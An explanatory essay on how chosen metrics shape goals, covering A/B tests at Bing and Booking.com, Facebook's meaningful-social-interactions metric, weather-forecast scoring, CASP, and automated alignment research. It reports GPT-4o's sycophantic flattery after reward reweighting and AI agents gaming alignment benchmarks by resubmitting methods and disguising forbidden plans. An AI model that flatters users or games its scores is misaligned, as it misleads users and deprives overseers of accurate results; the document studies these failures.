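A company with millions of users can compare two versions of a product by observing how people use them, rather than relying on a few graders. In this comparison, called an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to a control group, which keeps the existing version, or a treatment group, which gets the new one. If the groups' behaviour then differs by more than chance would plausibly explain, the new version is probably the cause.

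Someone still has to decide which behaviour matters. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) uses the term overall evaluation criterion (OEC) for the measure a company uses to decide whether to ship a change, which may be one quantity or a weighted combination of several. For example, the team behind Microsoft's property website used average revenue per user as its OEC when it tested six designs for a "Find a home" box, and the best design raised revenue per user by almost 10%. But only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

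### Better models, but not more bookings

Online tests can reveal faults that a model's score on stored records does not show. In *150 successful machine learning models*, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) reviewed about 150 models in use at Booking.com, the travel website. For some of these models, they compared an old and a new version both offline and online. Offline, they used AUROC or, for models that rank options, a score that rises as the right option gets closer to the top. Online, they ran randomised trials and compared business measures such as conversion, the share of visitors who book.

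Most of the new versions scored better offline, but Data Science Central's *Surprise*, which summarises the results, reports a correlation of −0.1 between the gain in score and the gain in conversion. With only a few dozen comparisons, a modest positive relationship remains possible. The new versions were also refinements of models that already worked, and the company found that introducing machine learning for the first time usually brought good results.

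The researchers suggest four reasons for the mismatch. A model may already have captured all the available value. The old and new versions may agree about most customers, which leaves few people on whom to detect a difference. Very accurate predictions may unsettle customers. Finally, the proxy target may be at fault. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was looking at. Customers clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, but were overwhelmed by the number of similar options and booked less.

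In that last case, a higher score on clicks meant a worse result. Bernardi and colleagues found that changing the task was often more valuable than improving the model. For instance, a model could learn customers' preferences from guest reviews instead of clicks.

A stand-in metric can also work well. Bookings are rare and noisy, so Airbnb built a measure that adds up a value for each listing a person views. *Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement* (2022) reports 31 experiments in which the new measure had less than half the variance of bookings and a correlation of 97% with them. Airbnb could check the measure against bookings because they arrive within weeks or months. The companies in the next three cases wanted outcomes that take longer to observe or are harder to define.

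### The fault that made Bing more money

The two main long-term goals of executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Then a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. During the test, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% in this group, and revenue per user rose by over 30%.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that when Bing showed bad results, people searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more relevant by comparison. If searches and ad clicks had been the right measures for experiments, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose. The researchers compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

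To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Bing's total query count is the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is no use as a metric in an A/B test because the design of the test fixes how many users are in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous because more queries may mean that people are struggling, but fewer may mean that they have given up. Bing wanted this number to fall only if people were still completing their tasks, which is hard to observe. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

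Suppose people in the control group have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. People who get worse results have 9.6 sessions with 2.3 queries each, or about 22. Total queries rise by 10% but sessions fall by 4%, so a team that looks at sessions will reject the change.

Sessions per user became a key component of Bing's OEC. In HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments*, Kohavi later called it the search engine's "northstar" metric, but noted that an OEC may also include factors such as revenue. Microsoft still wanted more revenue, but not at the expense of return visits. It kept its long-term goals and changed only what it used to judge experiments.

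In using the new measure, Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better experience will eventually attract more users, which this kind of A/B test cannot show. The measure also counts two sessions when a person gives up on a search at noon and tries again at two o'clock. For several of the team's key metrics, running an experiment for longer did not make the estimated effect more precise, so small harms could go unnoticed.

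### Facebook tries to measure meaningful interaction

Facebook made a much larger change, revising the stated purpose of its News Feed as well as the measure. In a 2015 email, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the aim for 2016 was to increase the time users spent by 12%, according to press reports cited in Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In January 2018, he announced that product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them "have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018).

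Zuckerberg's public reason was research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report another reason, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. Facebook's data scientists never fully explained the decline.

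The two reasons point to different measures. If the problem was well-being, Facebook could have kept asking people how they felt after using it. If the problem was falling activity, it needed to count comments. The new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), mostly counted activity. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives some of the weights from the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
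|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word insult could therefore score 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as 30 likes from strangers.

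Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who was interacting mattered more than how. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post as a result, which is different from how meaningful they found the feedback.

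Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research organisation, told Metz that the surveys seemed limited because the document did not mention asking about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that substantial research had gone into MSI and that it had run three tests before the launch.

In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer over those that got the most clicks, because a misleading title or picture can attract a click but will not keep people watching. It set an internal goal of one billion hours of watch time in 2013, according to Particle's *Zuckerberg Testifies in L.A. Trial*. Five years later, Facebook said it was overvaluing a similar measure, time spent.

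### The side effects that Facebook acted on

By Facebook's own measures, the change did much of what the company wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the platform each day. People also found content from close connections more meaningful. But many users said in surveys during the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had a stake in the matter. But in November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern across 13 other publishers and websites.

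Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, though the party may have preferred to blame Facebook for its own choices. Facebook's spokesperson pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But a ranking change can make political posts nastier without being the main source of political division.

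Staff proposed several fixes, including a cut to "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost for posts about health and civic matters would limit the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change. In a memo about a meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to a test but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

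Facebook had introduced its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric as a stand-in for worthwhile contact between people, but was now using it as a reason to reject a fix to the feed. This may be an example of what researchers call surrogation, in which people treat a measure as the thing it stands for. Hagey and Horwitz offer a more commercial explanation, that Zuckerberg worried about reducing engagement. Facebook earned almost all of its revenue by selling its users' attention to advertisers.

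The timing of other revisions partly supports the critics. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more recommended video. By contrast, about a year and a half passed between the November 2018 memo on negative comments and the change for health and civic posts. Facebook did not announce wider tests of a similar change for political content until August 2021.

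This gap probably exists partly because harm to politics was harder to measure than a fall in daily users. The fall appears on a chart within days, while staff had to piece together the harm from surveys, interviews and comment threads. But this doesn't explain Stepanov's memo, which describes a fix that Facebook had already tried and would not extend if it reduced MSI too much. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce these problems.

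Facebook also kept adjusting the weights. The "angry" reaction originally earned as many points as any other emoji, and later earned 1.5. In September 2020 staff announced that it would earn none. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". The new weight may well have improved the feed, but staff chose it partly for how it would look.

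### What Meta does with time spent now

Facebook has since moved away from the purpose it announced in 2018. In November 2025, a US court ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not hold an illegal monopoly. The court found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, as PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta* reports. They spend much of the rest watching short videos from strangers, recommended by an algorithm.

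That looks like a failure by the standard of 2018, but the judge, James Boasberg, saw it differently. In the excerpts from his ruling in *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he finds it impossible to believe that consumers would prefer the apps of a decade ago. However, he was judging competition, and people can prefer a product that does little for their friendships.

Time spent came up again in February 2026, when Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles trial. The 20-year-old plaintiff said that using Instagram as a child had addicted her and worsened her depression, which Meta disputed. Zuckerberg said that the company used to have goals for time spent but had deliberately replaced them with a focus on usefulness (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The plaintiff's lawyer showed later "milestones" in which average daily use of Instagram rose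 from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people found the platform valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*.

A milestone could be a forecast rather than a target, and the difference matters if nobody's work depends on reaching it. But if staff treat more minutes as evidence of more value, they may favour the same changes as they would under a formal goal. Zuckerberg assumed that people use something more when it is valuable to them. That is often true, but people also use something more when they find it hard to stop, and counting minutes doesn't distinguish between the two.

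### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates with several reward signals, which rate responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the update discussed in the post, OpenAI added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it could also reward the model for agreeing with users, since people sometimes prefer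 answers that agree with them.

OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74, even though the scores from each signal haven't changed.

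The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and thought that changes to the model's memory and fresher data might also have contributed. Testing it directly would require training the same update again without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI's accounts of the episode describe no such test.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, yet no test before release measured it. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

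The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just started training on. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. Testing the care-management algorithm on recorded costs had the same weakness.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

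Bing had replaced one metric with another, whereas OpenAI gave human judgement more power to overrule the metrics. The newsletter Interconnects, in its commentary on the episode, remarks that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky because it is hard to pin down what is wrong with an odd model. The testers in April had noticed a real problem without identifying it. If unease is enough to stop a launch, OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model that has nothing wrong with it. That seems reasonable when hundreds of millions of people use the product, some of them for advice about their mental health.

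### Leaving with the job done, or coming back tomorrow?

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes that the people ChatGPT helps will decide to subscribe.

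Return visits are close to the measure that Bing adopted and share its advantage over time spent, since a chatbot can't raise them just by dragging out a conversation. But they are probably a better sign of satisfaction for a search engine than for a chatbot, because few people grow attached to search results. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person may bring them back every day, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency.

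OpenAI's commercial interest makes this harder to judge from outside. In 2026, OpenAI's *The work now within reach* described subscriptions and usage-based prices as letting customers "spend more as they find more value", which is much the same assumption Zuckerberg made about time. The assumption is fairly safe for a business that pays an agent to fix its software, because the business can check whether the software works. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. For personal advice, such a measure would have to include people who stopped using ChatGPT because they no longer needed it, who would be counted as losses if success were measured by return visits.

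## What happens to a research field's goals when models do well on its measures?

A research field's working goals depend on what many separate groups decide to study. These groups often compare their models on a shared test, called a benchmark. Once most models do well on a benchmark, it no longer shows which methods are better, and researchers have to decide what to measure next. Protein scientists, weather forecasters and AI alignment researchers have all faced that decision in recent years.

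### Protein prediction before and after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Working out a shape in the laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to compute it from the amino acid sequence alone. Every two years since 1994, research groups have tested their methods in a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). According to CASP (2026), the organisers find proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve, and release only the sequences. Groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. Because the experimental structures are not yet public when groups submit their predictions, nobody can fit a method to them.

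For single proteins, the best-known score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculates the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the prediction scores 83.75. The looser limits give credit for the right overall fold even when the details are wrong, which was useful while most predictions were poor.

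In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considered a score of about 90 comparable with experimental results. The organisers dropped three categories for the next round, in 2022. In one, groups had predicted which pairs of amino acids touch each other, and in another they had improved a rough model. Both had been worth scoring as steps toward a full structure when nobody could predict one well. In the third, groups had estimated the accuracy of other people's models of single proteins.

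The organisers also tried new categories in 2022, including RNA and complexes of proteins with small molecules. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (2025) describes how they extended the contest's data systems to support these categories fully and handle further additions. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, calls the original problem of fold prediction nearly solved for single domains (the compact units that make up a protein), since the groups did not miss a single fold. But the organisers saw progress levelling off in some other areas.

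The organizers built the 2026 round around what current methods do badly. They gave immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, their own category because deep learning often fails on them and drug developers care about them. The other categories cover drug-like molecules bound to proteins, RNA and DNA, proteins that take several shapes, and difficult proteins, such as very large ones or those with few known relatives. Groups finished submitting predictions in September 2026, with results due at the end of November.

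CASP's call for new structures includes a rule of thumb for experimenters: if AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, can model a structure well, the structure is probably too easy, but "if it struggles, we want it." This keeps the contest useful to people who develop methods but makes the scores harder for everyone else to interpret. A lower average in 2026 than in 2020 could simply mean that the organisers had chosen harder proteins. The assessors also apply the previous round's criteria where they can, to show the effect of any change in scoring, but correcting for harder proteins would require running an older method on them. For protein complexes, one team supplies large sets of AlphaFold-based models, which could serve as a baseline.

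These revisions look much more like learning than drift. The organisers announced them between rounds, gave reasons, and chose problems partly for their practical value. They also moved toward problems that are harder to score. A protein that changes shape has no single correct structure, and for some of these proteins experimenters have only indirect, low-resolution data. Assessors will judge predictions for those proteins by how well the predictions fit the data. This test is less precise than GDT_TS but better suited to the way many proteins behave.

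### Why the best-scoring weather forecast was a blur

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. In the early 2020s, AI models trained on decades of past weather data began to match these forecasts using a small fraction of the computing power. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

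Developers trained GraphCast and many similar models to minimise squared error, and WeatherBench, an influential 2020 benchmark, mainly used the square root of the same measure. The models scored well, but the further ahead they forecast, the smoother their maps became, and small, intense weather systems faded.

To see the cause, suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit place A or place B, and the other place will stay calm. A forecaster who predicts a strength of 0.5 at each place is wrong by 0.5 at both, so the summed squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 wherever the storm goes. A forecaster who picks one place has an error of 0 if the guess is right, but a wrong guess misses the storm at one place and gives a false alarm at the other, for an error of 1 + 1 = 2. The sharp forecast therefore has an average error of 1, twice that of the blurred forecast.

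If the storm hits A with probability p, a forecast f has an expected squared error at A of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model toward the average of the possible outcomes. That average is often a sensible forecast for tomorrow's temperature, but in the example it describes a weak storm in both places. This cannot happen, and the forecast could mislead someone deciding whether to evacuate.

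Forecasters already had a better way to express this kind of uncertainty. Since the 1990s, they had run physics-based models many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. One way to judge an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent random draws from the ensemble, and E is the average over all such draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread among the forecasts. Without that credit, the ensemble in this example would score no better than a single guess.

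Suppose the ensemble has two members, one placing the storm at A and the other at B. Where the storm hits, one member is right and the other is wrong by 1, so the first term is 0.5. Two random draws pick different members half the time, so the second term is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Subtracting it from the first term gives a score of 0.25. The calm place also scores 0.25, so the total is 0.5. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is just its absolute error.

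| Forecast | Summed squared error | Summed CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One half at each place | 0.5 | 1 |
| A sharp guess at A or B, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble with one storm at A and one at B | 0.5 for the average of its members | 0.5 |

Squared error doesn't reward a model for keeping the two possibilities separate, but CRPS gives it a better score for showing both than for blurring them or choosing one.

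Changing the measure to CRPS solves one problem but leaves another when forecasters add up the score place by place. An ensemble in which one member has storms at both places and the other has none also scores 0.5, because each place still has one forecast of 1 and one of 0. This ensemble gives the right chance of a storm at each place but does not show that exactly one place will be hit, which would matter to a rescue service with only one crew. Catching the error takes a separate check, such as scoring the total strength across both places. The correct ensemble then has a CRPS of 0 and the faulty one has 0.5.

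AI developers took up these older ideas quickly. A new version of WeatherBench in 2023 added probabilistic scores and a way to detect blurring. In 2024, Google DeepMind published GenCast, which generates ensembles of sharp forecasts and beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 comparisons. ECMWF put a single AI forecast, trained on squared error, into regular operation in February 2025. In July it added an AI ensemble trained on a version of CRPS. Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, was also trained on CRPS.

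The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that combines AI and physics-based members. Both agencies began 2026 running AI ensembles alongside their physics-based systems. They also kept single forecasts, which remain useful to people who need one best estimate. NOAA developed its single-forecast model from GraphCast and reported that it predicted tropical cyclone tracks better at longer lead times but intensity worse. Blurring may partly explain the worse intensity forecasts, although the historical training data also tend to understate the strongest storms.

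Developers changed the metric and the form of the output, but the field's purpose was still to help people prepare for the weather. They had good reason to make these changes, because meteorologists could see on the maps that something was missing even though the scores were excellent.

### AI agents take on the alignment problems that have scores

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this work is easy to score, with public benchmarks for failures such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Other questions, such as whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable model, have no agreed test.

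Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked how much of the scorable work AI agents could do. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

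For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed 40% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

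The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, their top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also usually did better than no treatment in open-ended audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several measures of the same failure seems to have made it harder to raise the score without changing the behaviour.

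The researchers also paid 28 people with experience of AI safety research to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

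The researchers found that agents cheated to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a higher score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded the cheating attempts from the reported results, but they warn that an agent that pursued high scores more strongly could be harder to catch.

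### Can models judge which alignment problems are worth solving?

This division of labour leaves people to decide what to measure, so it matters whether AI models could do that too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

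Even experts found this hard. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to 68% for scores that researchers had revised after discussion and said they were strongly confident in. For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs whose confident scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which estimated human agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs.

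With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best model was only narrowly distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Models that do well on those tests may therefore not judge proposals well, but a benchmark this small could easily miss a modest advantage over guessing.

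The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the experts had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the researchers agreed it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The labels are also expert opinions, and nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worthwhile. To get reliable labels, the team had to leave out close calls and proposals on which people were unsure, though a research manager may need the most help with those.

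Models look stronger when people have already chosen the benchmarks, as they had for the agents that Chen and colleagues tested. People often use "research taste" to mean both choosing which method to try next for a given goal and choosing between goals, but only a good choice of method raises a measured score.

### Should alignment researchers start with what they can score?

Chen and colleagues start with measurable failures for three reasons: benchmarks can show whether a method helps, the work takes a lot of human time, and it is relatively safe to automate because an agent's success does not depend on persuading a person. A search for hidden deception in a future model would lack that assurance if nobody knew the right answer.

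frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, adds an argument about competition. AI companies already automate research that makes models more capable by giving agents tasks with a number to increase. If safety researchers don't build similar tasks, frmsaul argues, safety research will fall behind. Agents could take over the scored tasks and leave people free to study possible threats, design new metrics and interpret surprising results.

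The worry is that people and money will follow the scores instead. In the same online discussion, one of the *TASTE* researchers expects that people will by default build and optimise for benchmarks with easily checked answers, and is unsure whether the resulting skill will carry over to research that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues see a similar risk in their own approach. An agent has no benchmark to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have one, and failures that appear only after days of work will take far longer to study than those that appear in a 30-minute experiment.

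Success on the scored problems could also make people too confident about the rest. A method that fails on a jailbreak benchmark gets a low score, but failure on a task that is hard to supervise may go undetected. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that, even without sabotaging the research, automated agents might produce convincing work on such tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned a new system when they had not.

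An early experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how easily a good result can be overinterpreted. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to fix all ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% of the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the audit covered only those ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on the same type of audit. The researchers warn against treating the result as a measure of overall alignment.

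Both sides agree that scored tasks are useful but incomplete. They disagree mainly about what happens to the time that automation saves, and none of these experiments tracked how researchers used it. The case for starting with measurable problems is strong if people reserve some effort for problems that are not measurable, but weaker if a rising score becomes the reason for funding the next project.

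Some researchers are trying to make the harder work measurable. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of the kind of argument people use in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI, where experiments often cannot settle a question. Such benchmarks could reduce the imbalance, but, as with *TASTE*, it will be difficult to find judgements reliable enough to serve as answers.

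### Does AI narrow the range of topics that scientists study?

Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this kind of concentration across the natural sciences in a much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI, and checked it against experts' labels. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

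To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers, found the centre c of each batch, and measured the distance to the farthest paper p:

knowledge extent = max‖p − c‖

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers interpret this as a sign that many people work around the same popular results without building on each other's work.

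Individual scientists who used AI appeared to benefit. They published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. If AI caused these gains, scientists have a good reason to choose topics suited to AI, even if their field would gain more from work on neglected ones.

Hao and colleagues looked for features that might explain which topics AI papers cluster around. AI use was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relationship with funding priorities or a topic's earlier impact. This resembles how the car-finance team turned to credit scores, except that here whole groups of scientists may be choosing questions for which records already exist.

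The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, not a fall in the range of science as a whole, so the study does not show that AI caused science to narrow. If the AI papers were in addition to everything scientists would have studied anyway, science could have covered as wide a range of topics as before. Scientists in data-rich fields may also have been the first to find AI useful, without anyone changing topic. And the software may score papers that share a technique as similar partly because their abstracts describe the same methods. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other technique, such as a type of microscopy, would help test this.

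The career figures have similar limits. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but those who took up AI may still have had more ambition, money or help. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully identify a causal link between AI use and scientific impact. Researchers could test for narrowing more rigorously by following scientists before and after they began using AI, comparing them with similar scientists who did not, and checking whether the AI users' topics moved toward areas with more data.

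AlphaFold seems to have widened researchers' attention. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with research on proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second, a shift toward less-studied proteins. They found no such shift so far in early drug development. Because AlphaFold arrived at a known time and affected some proteins much more than others, this comparison is better evidence of cause, though only for one tool in one field.

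The two results are compatible. Most AI tools need plentiful data, which gives scientists a reason to work in areas where others have already collected it. AlphaFold, however, predicted protein structures that biologists did not have. For science more broadly, Hao and colleagues similarly recommend AI systems that help researchers gather new kinds of data from areas they could not previously study.

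## How do researchers study changing goals, and what do their methods miss?

AlphaFold arrived suddenly, so Hill and Stein could compare clear periods before and after it. Goals within a data science project rarely change at such a clear point. To show that a score changed a goal, a researcher needs to know what people wanted before they saw the score, when they saw it, and how well their final target served what they had wanted. Each common method provides only some of this information.

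| Method | What it captures well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace fieldwork | Arguments and dead ends as they happen | How common they are elsewhere |
| Interviews about past projects | People's reasons, across many employers | Steps that people forgot or never noticed |
| Vignettes (invented cases) | Judgements before and after a score | Deadlines, colleagues and hands-on work with data |
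| Controlled experiments | Whether a display caused a choice | Long projects with real consequences |
| Case studies by a tool's designers | What experts object to in a working model | What the team would have done without the tool |
| Stored records | Exact dates, versions and scores | Reasons, and anything nobody saved |

### Fieldwork and memory

Fieldwork is the closest researchers come to watching a goal change, and it records conversations that few people could reconstruct months later. Passi and Barocas, for example, quote field notes from 13 June 2017 on the credit scores near 500, and from 16 June on whether to buy more data.

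The paper's quotations about what the project was for come from interviews in November, after the project had stopped. The researcher on the team may have heard the same thing earlier, but readers cannot check whether people would have described the goal that way at the start. Even then, the business analyst who explained the failure in terms of credit scores also recalled, in the same interview, the older and broader question of lead quality. The analyst had evidently not forgotten the original purpose, so the case for goal drift is weaker than the explanation alone suggests.

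The researcher who worked at the company also led two other data science projects there, which the paper leaves out. Being a colleague gave the researcher access to everyday discussions, but may also have made them more likely to see problems as the data scientists did. Passi and Barocas chose a project in which the changes were easy to see, so their study can show how a goal changes but not how often goals change.

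Interviews cover more workplaces but depend more on memory, and someone who knows how a project ended can easily describe a series of accidents as if they had been planned. Guerdan and colleagues asked data scientists whether they had ever felt uncertain about a target and how they knew they had picked the "right" one. This part of the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, though the projects may have lasted months.

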